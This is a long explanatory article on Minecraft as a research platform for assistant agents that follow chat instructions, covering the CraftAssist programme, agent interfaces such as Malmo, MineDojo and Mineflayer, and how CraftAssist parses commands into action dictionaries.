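# Minecraft as a testbed for assistant agents that take instructions and learn from users

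## Why build an assistant inside Minecraft?

An assistant in Minecraft is a program that joins the game beside a human player and follows instructions typed in ordinary English in the game's text chat. The player might ask it to build a wall, dig a pit or walk to the blue house. Researchers build these assistants mostly to study how a machine can work out what a person means from a short and often careless instruction, and how the person can teach it when it gets the instruction wrong.

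The best-known argument for studying assistants in a game, and specifically in Minecraft, comes from a group at Facebook's AI laboratory. In *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019) laid out a research programme and invited others to join it, but reported no experiments. Alongside the paper, the group released a first working assistant, CraftAssist, as a starting point for others to improve (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019, *CraftAssist*).

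### The game

Minecraft is a construction game set in a coarse three-dimensional grid. Each cell of the grid, called a voxel, holds either one block or air. There are a few hundred types of block, including dirt, sand, glass, oak wood and ice. The game automatically generates each new world's terrain, with trees, mountains and fields made of the same blocks that players can remove and place elsewhere. Cows, pigs, sheep and hostile creatures, which players call mobs, roam the world. Most blocks stay where a player puts them even with nothing underneath, so builders rarely have to think about load or balance.

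Minecraft has two main modes. In survival mode, the player can be hurt and has to gather materials and combine them into more useful things, which is called crafting (three blocks of wood and three of wool make a bed). In creative mode, the player has unlimited blocks of every type, can fly, and can't be hurt. Gray and colleagues assume creative mode throughout, so building is the only activity left to discuss.

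Creative mode also has no winning condition. People build whatever they like, including houses, temples, roller coasters and whole cities, and the software can't measure whether a finished house is the one the player had in mind. A Minecraft assistant therefore can't learn from wins and losses as a chess program can, so Gray and colleagues gave theirs no numerical objective. Instead, the people who play with it set the tasks and judge the results.

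Several people can share a world on one server, where they chat by text and often build together. A program that implements the server's network protocol can log in the same way and appears to everyone else as another player. There are many possible companions for such a program. Szlam and colleagues cite 91 million monthly players in October 2018, and Host Havoc (2025), a company that rents out game servers, attributes a figure of 155 million for October 2025 to Microsoft's chief executive.

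### Grounding, and two ways of learning to act

When a player types "go to the blue house", the assistant has to connect the words to a particular group of blocks at particular coordinates. Grounding is this connection between words and the objects, places and actions they refer to in a given world. A program might define "house" correctly and still lack grounding for the word if it cannot pick out the house the player is looking at. Verbs need grounding too, since "build" has to result in certain blocks in certain cells, and so do relations like "left of", which depends on where the speaker is standing.

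Researchers who want a program to learn how to act usually use imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, they record people doing a task and train a model to predict what the person did next from what the person saw at each moment. This requires recordings of the right kind of behaviour. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples. The program tries things and receives a reward, a number that measures how well each attempt went, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. This requires a great many attempts and a way to score each of them.

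Szlam and colleagues saw problems with learning both from recordings and by trial and error. Recordings of ordinary Minecraft sessions show people playing for themselves, which is not how an assistant should behave. Researchers could pair people up and have one play the assistant, but this is hard to scale. Trial and error is difficult because an assistant needs a person to practise with, whereas a Go program can play against a copy of itself. The agents of 2019 also learned too slowly from correction for anyone to enjoy teaching them from scratch. This shortage of data shaped much of the research programme. If nobody can supply enough examples to train the whole assistant at once, it makes sense to ask which parts need to be learned at all.

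### Many easy tasks instead of one hard one

The machine-learning successes of the 2010s came mostly from taking one difficult, well-defined task, gathering a huge amount of data for it, and training a powerful model until it matched or beat people. Szlam and colleagues instead proposed an assistant that handles a large number of simple tasks, each specified by a human, perhaps badly. Although each task is simple, there are so many that the assistant will have seen most of them only a few times or never. It also often cannot tell from the instruction alone exactly what the task is.

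Players could in principle request any arrangement of blocks that fits in the computer's memory, but the group expected real requests to cluster in a tiny part of that range. People ask for houses and towers rather than a random scatter of glass and dirt. An assistant that handles the common requests would already be useful, even if it fails on the rare ones, and people who keep using it will go on supplying it with examples. The group presents this as a conjecture about what players want and offers no count of actual requests to support it.

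Their programme differs from most work on agents in simulated worlds in how the assistant carries out a task. Once the assistant knows that it should build a certain tower at a certain spot, a standard path-finding algorithm gets it there and a short script places the blocks. This is routine because a program can read the state of the game world directly instead of working it out from an image. The same tower might take hundreds or thousands of individual moves and placements, which would be very hard for a system that had to learn every move by trial and error. Szlam and colleagues saw no merit in making the assistant learn this way. They asked how well it could understand a player "given the most favorable representations" of the world that engineers could provide. With perception and movement already handled, the remaining problem is to work out what the player intends.

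Favourable representations have a second use, and I think it is fair to call this the most original part of the paper.

The player and the assistant share knowledge of the game's objects and rules. If a player says "build a smiley" and the assistant doesn't know the word, it can still infer that a smiley is an object made of blocks, because that is what people build. It can relate "small" to the number of blocks in an object and "close" to the number of steps it had to walk. The game also labels each type of block and creature, so the assistant doesn't have to learn to recognize a pig from different angles or in different light. The assistant can thus use the game's inner workings directly to interpret what players say. In most simulated worlds of the time, this counted as cheating, because researchers treated the environment as an obstacle for testing a learning algorithm.

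The last part of the argument is that players might be willing to teach the assistant. Minecraft is fun, its players are used to chatting while they build, and a bot's building mistakes may amuse them, whereas a bank chatbot's mistakes would anger them. But their willingness depends on the assistant responding to feedback at once, learning as much as possible from each correction, and not annoying them with repeated questions.

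### A tower with a smiley on top

Szlam and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented exchange. A player types "build a tower 15 blocks tall and then put a giant smiley on top". The assistant agrees and starts building. To get this far, it needs to know what a tower is and how to build one, that "15 blocks tall" refers to the tower's height, what a smiley looks like in blocks, and where "on top" is. It must also decide how big "giant" is. Szlam and colleagues considered all this nontrivial but straightforward with 2019 techniques.

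Then the player interrupts with "wait, stop, make every other block red". "Red" is easy to interpret, but "stop" is harder because the player wants the assistant to continue the job in a different form. The assistant has to recognise that the new instruction is about the thing it is building, even though it mentions neither the tower nor the smiley, and it has to revise a plan that is already half carried out. "Every other" is also ambiguous. In a tower one block thick it can only mean alternate layers, but in a thicker tower it could mean alternate layers or a chequered pattern.

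In another version, the assistant does not know the phrase "every other". It works out that the player wants to change the current job, identifies the phrase as the part it cannot interpret, and asks what it means. The player offers to show it and stacks a few blocks in alternating colours. From that one stack, the assistant is supposed to learn a rule it can apply to fences, floors and smileys. The paper says this was beyond what its authors could achieve.

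A second exchange shows why they wanted it anyway. The player sends the assistant to "that tower with the gargoyles". The assistant doesn't know what gargoyles are, but it sees only one tower, so it walks there and asks whether this tower has them. The player says yes. The assistant asks what a gargoyle is, learns that it is the monster on top, climbs up and checks that it has found the right thing. From a few short messages, it has learned that a gargoyle is an object made of blocks rather than, say, a property such as height. It also has one example with rough outlines and a link between the word and "monster". A conventional system could learn the same from a large set of labelled gargoyles, or from rewards over many attempts to walk to the right object, but the conversation would need far less data. Szlam and colleagues called dialogue at this level science fiction, so both examples describe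 a goal and are not evidence that anyone could reach it.

### Why not Siri, a robot or a simulated kitchen?

In 2019, commercial assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant could already do thousands of things through conversation, but outsiders could hardly use them for research. Their makers kept the code private, hundreds or even thousands of engineers maintained it, and a failed experiment could annoy paying customers and damage a brand. The assistants also needed a great deal of knowledge about the world. University researchers who worked on dialogue therefore tended to pick one narrow job, such as booking a restaurant or a flight, so their assistants didn't have to work out what kind of task they had been given.

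A robot would act in the real world, where grounding matters most, but the paper uses Minecraft because a robot's actions are hard to script. Walking to a house and stacking fifteen blocks are solved problems in Minecraft but still research projects for a robot in a laboratory, so a team using one to study misunderstood instructions would spend much of its time on gripping and balance.

By 2019 researchers had built several simulated homes, including House3D, AI2-THOR and Habitat, mostly for tasks such as finding a room or answering a question about what is in it. Szlam and colleagues acknowledged that these look much more like the real world than Minecraft does, but they thought Minecraft offered a richer range of tasks, and they pointed out that people don't visit simulated homes for fun. Competitive games such as StarCraft and Go have many human players, but the program is their opponent.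 Minecraft already had research platforms, though most of the work on them used reinforcement learning and left out conversation with a human partner.

The comparison is still a good account of what was convenient in 2019. But it depends on the hope that players will come, and the paper had little evidence for that beyond the size of the player base.

### Earlier work with words and blocks

Conversation about blocks is one of the oldest experiments in artificial intelligence. Winograd's 1971 MIT dissertation, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described SHRDLU, a program that answered questions and carried out commands in typed English. It controlled a simulated arm that moved a few virtual blocks and pyramids, and it used the scene to work out what a sentence meant. The survey *Visualizing Natural Language Descriptions* (2016) gives the example "Put the red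 pyramid on the block in the box", which might refer to a pyramid that is already on a block or to a block that is in the box. If SHRDLU found only one red pyramid in the scene, "the red pyramid" was enough to identify it, and "on the block" could be part of the destination.

Later researchers have been skeptical of how much SHRDLU achieved. *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes its apparent success to handwritten rules in a finite grammar, which soon fail to cover real language. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) adds that SHRDLU avoided perception, because its world existed only in memory, and language learning, because Winograd had programmed the language in. It also faced no other agents or unexpected events. An assistant on the Facebook plan also avoids perception, but other players can change the world around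 it in unexpected ways, and it is supposed to learn words from them.

*Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) returned to a world of blocks forty-five years after SHRDLU, but without built-in English. In its game, SHRDLURN, only the human sees the target arrangement of coloured blocks. The human types an instruction in any language, and the computer lists the results of the actions it ranks as most likely. The human then scrolls to the correct result and selects it, which moves the blocks. The computer starts with a small formal language of actions, such as removing the top block from every stack with a red top, but no information about which words go with which action. It gives each candidate action $z$ for an utterance $x$ a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^{\top}\phi(x,z))$, where $\phi$ records which word patterns occur together with which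 pieces of the action and $\theta$ holds the weights. The computer learns by adjusting these weights after every choice the human makes.

After learning "remove red", the computer mistakenly took "remove cyan" to mean the same thing, because it now associated the word "remove" strongly with removing red blocks. A child would reason that somebody who wanted the red ones gone would have said "red" again. Wang and colleagues built in that reasoning by having the computer estimate how likely a cooperative speaker would be to choose these words for each action. In their worked example, the probability that "remove cyan" means removing red falls from 0.6 to 0.24, while the probability of the correct reading rises from 0.2 to 0.38, making it the more likely one.

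They paid 100 people three dollars each to play, and the computer started from zero with each one. For the ten most successful players, its first guess was right 48.6% of the time, or 52.8% with the reasoning about speakers. Across all 100, the figures were 33.3% and 33.8%, so the refinement helped almost only those who were consistent to begin with. Good players adapted to the machine, for example by shortening "Remove the red ones" to "Remove red". But 22 of the 100 never taught it a language and mostly got through by scrolling, typing single letters or "how are you". The players were paid strangers rather than Minecraft enthusiasts, but the result is still a warning for any plan that relies on ordinary users as teachers, since a fifth of them may teach nothing and the rest will differ widely in how well they teach. Szlam and colleagues named this work as an inspiration, along with a 2017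 successor in which people taught a computer to build shapes in a voxel grid.

Neither project shows how people talk to a companion inside Minecraft. *How Players Speak to an Intelligent Game Character Using Natural Language Messages* (Allison, Luger and Hofmann, 2018) studied this with a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which eighteen high-school students played alongside a character that seemed to be an AI and to learn from them, while a person secretly helped control it. The students sent 186 messages, about ten each. How they wrote depended on how far they treated the character as human and how interested they were in interacting with it. The sample is too small to show how common each attitude is, but the variation means that an assistant cannot count on one style of instruction or on an interested player.

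### Does scripting dodge the real problem?

Many researchers in 2019 would have objected that the programme skips the hard part, which is learning concepts from experience. In their view, a word like "tower" gets its meaning from seeing towers and moving around them, but this assistant receives block types as ready-made labels and builds by script. They would have expected it to do only what its programmers had scripted, which is roughly what happened to SHRDLU. In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), by contrast, the agent learns to connect words to low-level perception and action. The paper criticizes much earlier work for relying so heavily on hand-written grammars, or on simplified settings, that little learning took place.

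Szlam and colleagues agreed that the risk is real and that scripts alone will not bring real progress. They did not object to training one network on everything from raw pixels to actions, but they thought it too difficult in the near term and likely to take effort away from understanding and put it into perception and movement. Their main reply was that working out what a person wants, and learning from what the person says, would remain hard even with better perception. The interrupted tower partly supports them, because an assistant with perfect vision would still have to work out that "stop" was not meant literally. They also wanted to replace scripted parts with learned ones gradually, wherever that proved useful. CraftAssist's design makes the comparison between such a mixed system and a single trained network more concrete.

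The reply is weaker against a second form of the worry, which is that an assistant may learn to understand people only in a world where everything carries a label. The position paper mostly responds by limiting its goal. It aims "only" at learning within Minecraft, and allows that even this might require an understanding of the real world. Facebook AI's public announcement, *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft* (2019), went further, expressing the hope that lessons from the game could lead to better assistants across many real-world situations. The position paper gives that hope little support, because its argument depends on conveniences that the real world lacks. Experiments would have to show whether anything learned in the game carries over.

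## What software connects an agent to the game?

An agent connects to Minecraft through an interface, which is software that gives it information from the game and lets it act in the world. Some researchers modify the game, others write bots that log in to a server as players do, and others build simplified imitations that run much faster. The interface determines how much of a task the agent has to do for itself, so two agents can succeed equally often at building a house and still differ greatly in what they can do.

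### Modifying the game

When a person plays Minecraft, a program called the client draws the view on the screen and reads the keyboard and mouse. Researchers can modify the client so that it sends the view to an agent and carries out the agent's choices. Microsoft released software of this kind, Malmo, in 2016. *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, by Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, presents it as a platform for developing flexible agents that learn many different tasks.

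Malmo is a mod, an add-on that changes how the game behaves. Researchers can write the agent in any programming language, according to Microsoft Research's *Project Malmo* (2016). They can also choose between continuous movement and a simpler mode in which each command moves the agent one block, both described in MOSAIC's *Project Malmo (Microsoft Research)*, the documentation of a platform that includes thirteen Malmo missions. Much of the early research used the simpler mode and toy tasks, often with movement in only two dimensions.

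MineRL (2019) built on Malmo and added recordings of people playing, which an agent can learn from by imitation. Early versions gave the agent some shortcuts, such as the "equip" action in MineRL's *Environment Handlers* (version 0.4), which takes an item from the agent's inventory by name. Version 1.0 dropped such shortcuts, so the agent has to open the inventory screen and move the mouse over it as a person would. *GROOT* (2023), a paper about an agent that learns from gameplay videos, gives this similarity to human play as the main reason for choosing MineRL.

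*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) uses the human-like interface for the BASALT tasks, a set of Minecraft tasks that a program can't easily score. The agent receives a 640-by-360-pixel image and responds with key presses and mouse movements twenty times a second. *BEDD* also includes 361 hours of recordings of people doing the tasks, or 26 million image-action pairs.

*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends MineRL with more than 3,000 tasks, along with over 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, 6,735 wiki pages and 340,000 Reddit posts about the game. The agent sees the screen and also receives its position, health and inventory as data, and the names of the blocks in the 3 × 3 × 3 cells around it. At each step it picks a movement and can add a further action such as "craft", followed by one of 244 items (MineDojo, *Action Space*). One "craft" action replaces everything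 a person does in the crafting menu. The agent also receives a list of the actions that would currently work. Researchers can switch to keyboard and mouse control with a MineDojo setting, but the shortcuts are on by default.

*MineStudio* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2024) returned to the human interface and combined the tools for training and testing agents in one package. The agent sees a single image, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. According to MineStudio's *General Information*, an agent may perform poorly if the method of shrinking the image differs between training and use. The package also includes several trained agents, as well as recordings that OpenAI paid people to make, some of which show house building.

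None of the twenty actions in MineStudio's standard list sends a chat message. An agent limited to these actions can follow an instruction from the experimenter, but it can't ask the player which house to go to. MineDojo's actions don't include chat either. Leaving out chat makes sense in software meant for agents that play alone, but a researcher who wants an assistant has to add it.

### Joining as another player

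A bot can log in through the network protocol, the format that a server and its players' clients use to exchange messages. This kind of bot needs no screen and no changes to the server.

Gray and colleagues wrote their own client to connect the CraftAssist agent to the game. They used it with Cuberite, an open-source server developed outside Microsoft, because they could easily modify Cuberite to record what happened in the game. They also used the server to collect 2,586 houses built by people. Each participant had thirty minutes to build a house, and the server recorded every action.

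Mineflayer, a JavaScript library that the PrismarineJS project has published since 2013, saves researchers from writing a Minecraft client from scratch. Its functions let a program look up blocks, walk, dig, place things and send chat messages, and an add-on finds a route to a given spot. Many language-model agents of the 2020s use Mineflayer because a language model can write calls to these functions much more easily than it can steer a mouse.

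An ordinary Minecraft server keeps running while a bot computes its next action. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects language-model agents to the game through Mineflayer. The game can either advance in fixed steps, so that slow responses don't hurt the agents' performance, or run in real time. The benchmark includes tasks such as building a shelter before a flood of lava arrives, and the agents have roughly 25 to 44 seconds on average, depending on the task, before a failure becomes irreversible. In real time, they often failed because the language model took too long to respond. Results from a game that pauses for the agent therefore can't show whether a player would tolerate the agent as a building partner.

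### Imitating the game for speed

Reinforcement learning requires many attempts, and the real game is slow. Cai and colleagues describe the speed of MineRL and MineDojo as an obstacle to this kind of training. Some groups have therefore written small programs that imitate the parts of Minecraft they need.

IGLU, a competition for agents that follow building instructions, uses an environment written by its organisers. In the version that *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (2022) describes, the agent starts in an empty building zone of 11 × 11 × 9 cells. It receives a 64 × 64 pixel image, a map of the blocks in the zone, its own position, a count of its blocks and the text of a recorded conversation between two people. It has to reproduce the structure that resulted from the conversation. The attempt ends if the agent steps outside the zone.

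For the following year's competition, the organisers rewrote the environment in Python, basing it on a simplified Minecraft clone. *IGLU 2022* (2022) reports that the new version runs at 17,000 steps a second without images and 4,000 with them, which is 85 and 20 times as fast as before. Both ratios imply that the older version ran at about 200 steps a second. Ten million steps of practice would have taken about fourteen hours in the older version, but take about ten minutes in the new one without images, or forty-two minutes with them.

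The trade-off for this speed is a much smaller world. The agent can walk or fly, and it can place and break blocks of six colours. The player is represented only by a transcript of a conversation between two people, so the agent can't ask about anything they did not discuss. Crafter, an even simpler imitation included in Fan and colleagues' comparison of platforms, reduces the game to two dimensions.

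### The options compared

In the last column of the table, "unconfirmed" means that the software may or may not still have a maintainer.

| Software | What the agent observes | What it can do | Can a person join and chat? | Data supplied | Upkeep in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malmo (2016) | Pixels, plus game data if the experimenter wants it | Continuous movement or one-block steps, placing and breaking | Yes, if the experiment provides for it | None | Project complete; last code change in late 2023 |
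| MineRL (2019) | Pixels; early versions add data such as inventory | Keys and mouse; early versions add shortcuts | Version 0.4.4 has an interactive mode; chat is an optional addition | 60 million frames of human play; later, 2,000 hours from paid players | Unconfirmed; MineStudio builds on it |
| MineDojo (2022) | Pixels, inventory, health, position, 27 nearby cells | Movement plus one-step "craft", "equip" and "place" | Not designed for it; no chat action | Videos, wiki pages and Reddit posts | Unconfirmed |
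| MineStudio (2024) | Pixels; block data available separately | Keys and mouse | Not designed for it; no chat action | OpenAI's recordings and several trained agents | "Under development"; latest known release May 2025 |
| CraftAssist client with Cuberite (2019) | Block types in view, nearby block map, chat text | Small steps, single placements, scripted commands such as "move to" | Yes | 2,586 recorded house builds; instructions with their meanings | Unconfirmed |
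| Mineflayer (2013) | Block map, creatures and chat, all as data | Function calls such as "place", "dig" and "go to" | Yes | None | In use in June 2026; upkeep unconfirmed |
| IGLU grid world (2021, rewritten 2022) | Small image, inventory, direction or position, recorded dialogue; the 2021 version adds a block map | Walk or fly, place and break | No | Conversations with the structures they produced | Unconfirmed |

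Malmo's status is the clearest, since Microsoft marks the project as complete. Its code last changed in late 2023, on 12 October according to Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* or 4 December according to Ecosyste.ms. MOSAIC nevertheless describes its own connection to Malmo as under active development. MineStudio also describes itself as under development, though as of February 2026 its latest announced release was from May 2025.

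Updating the connecting software matters more for assistants than for agents that play alone. Malmo works with Minecraft 1.11.2, the CraftAssist client with 1.12.2 and MineRL 1.0 with 1.16.5. A player with a current copy of the game can't normally join a server running one of these old versions. Szlam and colleagues hoped that ordinary players would use and teach the assistant, but this becomes less convenient with every year that the software isn't updated.

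### A three-block tower, three ways

Suppose a player types "build a three-block tower", and the agent already has some stone. With keyboard and mouse control, it might do the following:

1. Press the number key that selects the stone.
2. Move the mouse until the view points straight down.
3. Jump, and right-click while in the air to put a block underneath.
4. Land on the block, then jump and right-click again, twice more.

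A jump lifts the player about one and a quarter blocks, so the new block fits under the player for only about 0.3 seconds. The whole job takes about two seconds, or around forty decisions at twenty actions a second. The agent also has to recognise from the picture that it has landed.

An interface that places single blocks reduces this to three decisions. The agent asks for stone at (10, 64, 5), (10, 65, 5) and (10, 66, 5), where the middle number is the height, and the software handles the jumping and aiming. The agent can still choose the wrong cell or the wrong order. If it asks for the top block first, the placement will fail because a new block needs a neighbour to attach to.

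For a command such as "build a tower of height 3 here", a programmer has already written the script that places the blocks, so the agent only has to decide which command the user's sentence calls for.

Suppose three agents, one for each interface, all build the tower in 90 of 100 attempts. If each of $n$ decisions is right with probability $p$ and any wrong decision ruins the tower, the success rate is $p^n$. The agent that issues one command needs $p = 0.90$, the agent that makes three placements needs about 0.965, and the agent that makes forty decisions with the keyboard and mouse needs about 0.997. This calculation exaggerates the gap somewhat, since a real agent can notice a missed jump and try again, but the third agent has still done something much harder.

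When the agent with the single command fails, it has almost certainly misunderstood the instruction, because the script rarely goes wrong. The agent using the keyboard and mouse may also fail because it clicked too late, even if it understood the instruction. Researchers who want to measure understanding therefore have good reason to use the simpler interface, as the CraftAssist group did.

Cai and colleagues object that language-model agents "oversimplify the Minecraft problem" by relying on Mineflayer's functions. This criticism is fair when a paper presents such an agent as a skilled Minecraft player. It is weaker against a study of how well an assistant interprets instructions, as long as the study makes clear what those functions do.

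Researchers haven't always been clear about what their agents could observe and do in the game. For several years, a standard challenge in MineRL was to obtain a diamond, which requires many steps of gathering materials and crafting tools. Milani and colleagues point out that many of the methods that supposedly solved it had access to the full game state instead of pixels, used heavily simplified actions or made the game easier. Their rules for BASALT let agents observe only pixels and forbid changes to the environment, but permit simplified actions if every method in the comparison gets them.

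The definition of success can also vary. *Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks from Pixels and Natural Language Instructions* (2022), which uses the IGLU grid world, scores a structure by its F1, a number that combines precision (the share of placed blocks that belong to the target) with recall (the share of the target that the agent built):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

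An agent that correctly places two of the tower's three blocks has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so it scores 0.8 even though the tower is unfinished. The training reward in *IGLU 2022* also does not depend on where the structure stands. An agent could earn the full reward for a tower at the wrong end of the building zone, even if the player had asked for it beside the door.

### What the block map reveals

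A block map lists the type of block at each position, including positions behind a wall, inside a hill or underground. In their description of CraftAssist, Gray and colleagues note that human players can't see this information in normal play. They advise researchers not to use the function that reads the map if they want to compare a bot's perception and movement with a person's. A bot that used it could dig straight to a diamond that a human opponent would have to search for.

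MineDojo treats large block maps as privileged information. It also has a lidar sensor, which sends out rays and returns the exact type of whatever each ray hits. MineDojo's *Privileged Observation* describes both as "restricted in favor of fairness", and agents aren't allowed to use the lidar in the official tasks. However, Fan and colleagues used lidar data to calculate rewards during training. An agent trained this way may therefore owe some of its skill to information that no player has, even if it acts only on permitted observations.

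Every MineDojo agent receives data on the 3 × 3 × 3 cells around it. MineDojo's *Observation Space* compares this to the way people perceive the blocks around them, but the data gives exact block names, even for blocks behind the agent's back. MineStudio keeps its block data out of the standard observation and supplies it separately, so a researcher has to add it deliberately. This is easy to do, because *MCU* (2023), a benchmark built on MineStudio, notes that users can override what the agent observes and issue cheat commands. The benchmark itself uses commands to set up its tasks.

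The block map can cause trouble for an assistant even when nobody is comparing the assistant with a human. Suppose a player who can see only one blue house says "go to the blue house", and a second one stands behind a hill. An assistant that searches the block map finds both, and it may walk to the wrong one or ask a question that makes no sense to the player. To avoid this, it would have to work out what the player can see as well as what exists.

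Programmers can limit the agent's view instead. Yi and colleagues give each of their Mineflayer bots a fixed perception range, and CraftAssist provides a 64 by 64 grid that covers only what is in the bot's line of sight. Each cell of that grid still contains an exact block type and distance, so the bot doesn't have to recognize a distant patch of brown as "Oak Wood", as a person would.

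## How does an assistant turn a chat message into actions?

The assistant receives a player's message as text and has to turn it into movement, changes to blocks or a reply. An end-to-end system uses a single network trained to map the words and the state of the world directly to actions. Gray and colleagues instead built CraftAssist from separate modules with defined inputs and outputs. They scripted many of the modules by hand and trained a semantic parser, a network that translates a sentence into a formal structure that a program can execute. Facebook has since archived the code, which last changed in November 2020 according to Ecosyste.ms.

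### Following "go to the blue house"

Suppose a player types "go to the blue house". A script called the Dialogue Manager checks the message for obscene or illegal words and passes it to the parser. The parser returns an action dictionary, CraftAssist's formal structure for the meaning of one chat message. With the misprints in the published example corrected, the dictionary is:

```
{ "dialogue_type": "HUMAN_GIVE_COMMAND",
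  "action": {
    "action_type": "MOVE",
    "location": {
      "location_type": "REFERENCE_OBJECT",
      "reference_object": {
        "has_colour": [0, [3, 3]],
        "has_name":   [0, [4, 4]] }}}}
```

The dictionary records that the player is giving a command, that the command is to move, and that the destination is an object with a certain colour and name. It gives the positions of "blue" and "house" in the message instead of the words themselves. Counting starts from zero, so "blue" is word 3 and "house" is word 4. The 0 before each pair refers to the most recent sentence.

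Every message gets one of four types. HUMAN_GIVE_COMMAND is for instructions, and GET_MEMORY is for questions about the world, such as how big something is. PUT_MEMORY is for information or feedback from the player, such as "that brown thing is a shed". Anything that calls for no action is a NOOP, short for "no operation". Each type has a script, which Gray and colleagues call a dialogue object, that determines what to do with the dictionary.

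The Interpreter is the dialogue object that handles commands. The parser produces its dictionary from the text alone, so the Interpreter has to ground it in the game world. It searches the assistant's memory for an object that is both "blue" and a "house". If it finds one, it creates a Move task with the house's coordinates as the target.

A task is a script with a clear goal. The assistant has tasks to move, build, destroy, dig, fill a hole, create an animal and dance. Undo reverses an earlier task, and Loop repeats one until a condition holds, so the assistant can, for example, dig until it hits bedrock. The Move task finds its route with A\* search, which keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest sum of steps already taken and estimated steps remaining. CraftAssist's version can also break blocks in the way and replace them. The assistant sends the route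 to the server as a sequence of single steps.

The assistant keeps its tasks on a stack and advances the top one a little at a time, checking for new messages in between. A new task goes on top and runs first. If the player types "dig a hole here" while the assistant is walking somewhere, the assistant digs the hole and then resumes walking. Tasks can also add other tasks, so Build will put a Move on the stack if the assistant is too far away to place blocks. Running the newest command first suits a player who has changed their mind, but it works less well for one who typed two commands in a row and expected the assistant to carry them out in that order.

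### Finding the house in memory

The game stores blocks but doesn't record which ones form a house. CraftAssist therefore periodically searches its surroundings for connected groups of blocks that don't occur naturally, and saves each complete group as one object in a database. It ignores grass and stone unless a person or a bot put them there. This rule is easy to program, but it treats two houses joined by a fence as a single object and doesn't register natural hills.

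The database holds facts about each object as triples, such as (object 12, has_tag, "house"). Hand-written rules supply some properties. An object's colour comes from its most common block types, and words such as "tiny" and "huge" correspond to ranges of length. For "the barn left of the house", the assistant looks for the nearest barn to the left of the house from the speaker's point of view. The database also records animals, past chats and the tasks the assistant has carried out.

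Names are harder to obtain than colours. In the released version, the assistant stores the tag "house" in memory when a player says something like "that object is a house". Gray and colleagues also allow neural networks to add tags, and they supply one that labels each voxel of an object as part of a wall, roof, floor and so on. But if no player or network has added the tag "house", a search for a blue house will find nothing, even if the player is looking straight at one.

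A player can teach the assistant a name without anyone retraining a network. If the player points out a structure and says "that is a gazebo", the assistant stores the tag. When the player later types "go to the gazebo", the parser only has to mark "gazebo" as a name for the memory search to find a match. But the tag belongs to that one structure. The assistant hasn't learned what gazebos have in common, so it can't recognise a second one. This falls well short of the gargoyle conversation that Szlam and colleagues imagined.

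### Two houses and one "destroy"

Suppose memory holds two objects tagged "house" and the player types "destroy the house". The parser can easily interpret this as a command to destroy an object called a house. The ambiguity appears only when the Interpreter searches memory and finds two matches. The Interpreter can then ask the player which house they meant, but the assistant has to keep track of the unfinished command while it waits for the answer.

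It does this with a second stack, for dialogue objects:

1. The Interpreter, which is handling the command, puts an object called ConfirmReferenceObject on top of itself.
2. ConfirmReferenceObject adds a Say object, which sends the question to the player.
3. Once the question is out, ConfirmReferenceObject adds an AwaitResponse object, which waits for a reply.
4. The player's next message goes to the object on top of the stack.
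5. With the reply, the Interpreter can settle on one house and create a Destroy task.

The fourth step lets the player answer a question with a single word. A "yes" means little as a new message, but here it goes to an object that is waiting for the answer to that question.

Programmers decide in advance when the assistant should ask for clarification. *droidlet* (Pratik, Chintala and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the architecture that also runs on a robot. In the paper's example, the agent asks only if its memory contains no matching object. If several objects match, it takes the one nearest to where the person is pointing or looking, or failing that the one nearest to itself. This rule is sensible for "go to the chair", where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, but it would be a poor one for "destroy the house". In Minecraft, the player could still ask the agent to undo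 the mistake.

### How the parser builds the dictionary

Commercial and academic dialogue systems have long represented requests as frames, which are forms with slots for details such as the destination. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the idea to GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977. An action dictionary is similar, but a slot can contain another frame with its own slots, so the structure is a tree.

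*CraftAssist Instruction Parsing* (Jernite, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) uses the example "Make three oak wood houses to the left of the dark grey church". The tree for this command has one branch for what to build and another for where. Some of its endpoints take a value from a fixed list, such as BUILD for the action and LEFT for the direction. Others are spans, which point to words in the sentence: "three", "oak wood", "houses", "dark grey" and "church".

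The parser first runs a recurrent network over the sentence in both directions, which gives a vector $h_t$ for each word that also reflects the words around it. For each node $n$ that the grammar allows at a given point, it then computes another vector, $r_n$. It does so by attention, a weighted sum of the word vectors in which the words most relevant to that node count most. From $r_n$ it calculates whether the node belongs in the tree:

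$$p(a_n = 1) = \sigma(r_n \cdot p_n)$$

Here $p_n$ is a vector of learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the node takes a value from a fixed list, a second formula gives each value a probability:

$$p(c_n) = \mathrm{softmax}(M^c_n r_n)$$

The matrix $M^c_n$ is also learned, and softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a span, the parser scores the positions in the sentence:

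$$p(s_n) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(r_n^{\top} M^s_n (h_1, \ldots, h_T)\big)$$

This is the probability that the span starts at each of the $T$ words, and a matching formula gives the probabilities for its end. Because the parser chooses word positions, it can copy "gazebo" even if no training sentence contained the word. Word vectors built partly from fragments of spelling also help somewhat, since they give an unfamiliar word its own vector. The memory search then determines whether the copied word refers to anything.

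The parser starts at the root and works down one branch before it moves to the next. If it predicts that a node is absent, it skips everything below that node. This saves computation, but one wrong prediction near the top can remove a whole branch. Jernite and colleagues found that missing parent nodes caused most of the errors at the ends of branches.

The paper compares three versions of the network. One makes each decision from the sentence alone. Seq2Tree also uses the decisions it has already made about the parent node and earlier branches. SentenceRec modifies Seq2Tree to also carry forward the information it took from the sentence at each of those decisions.

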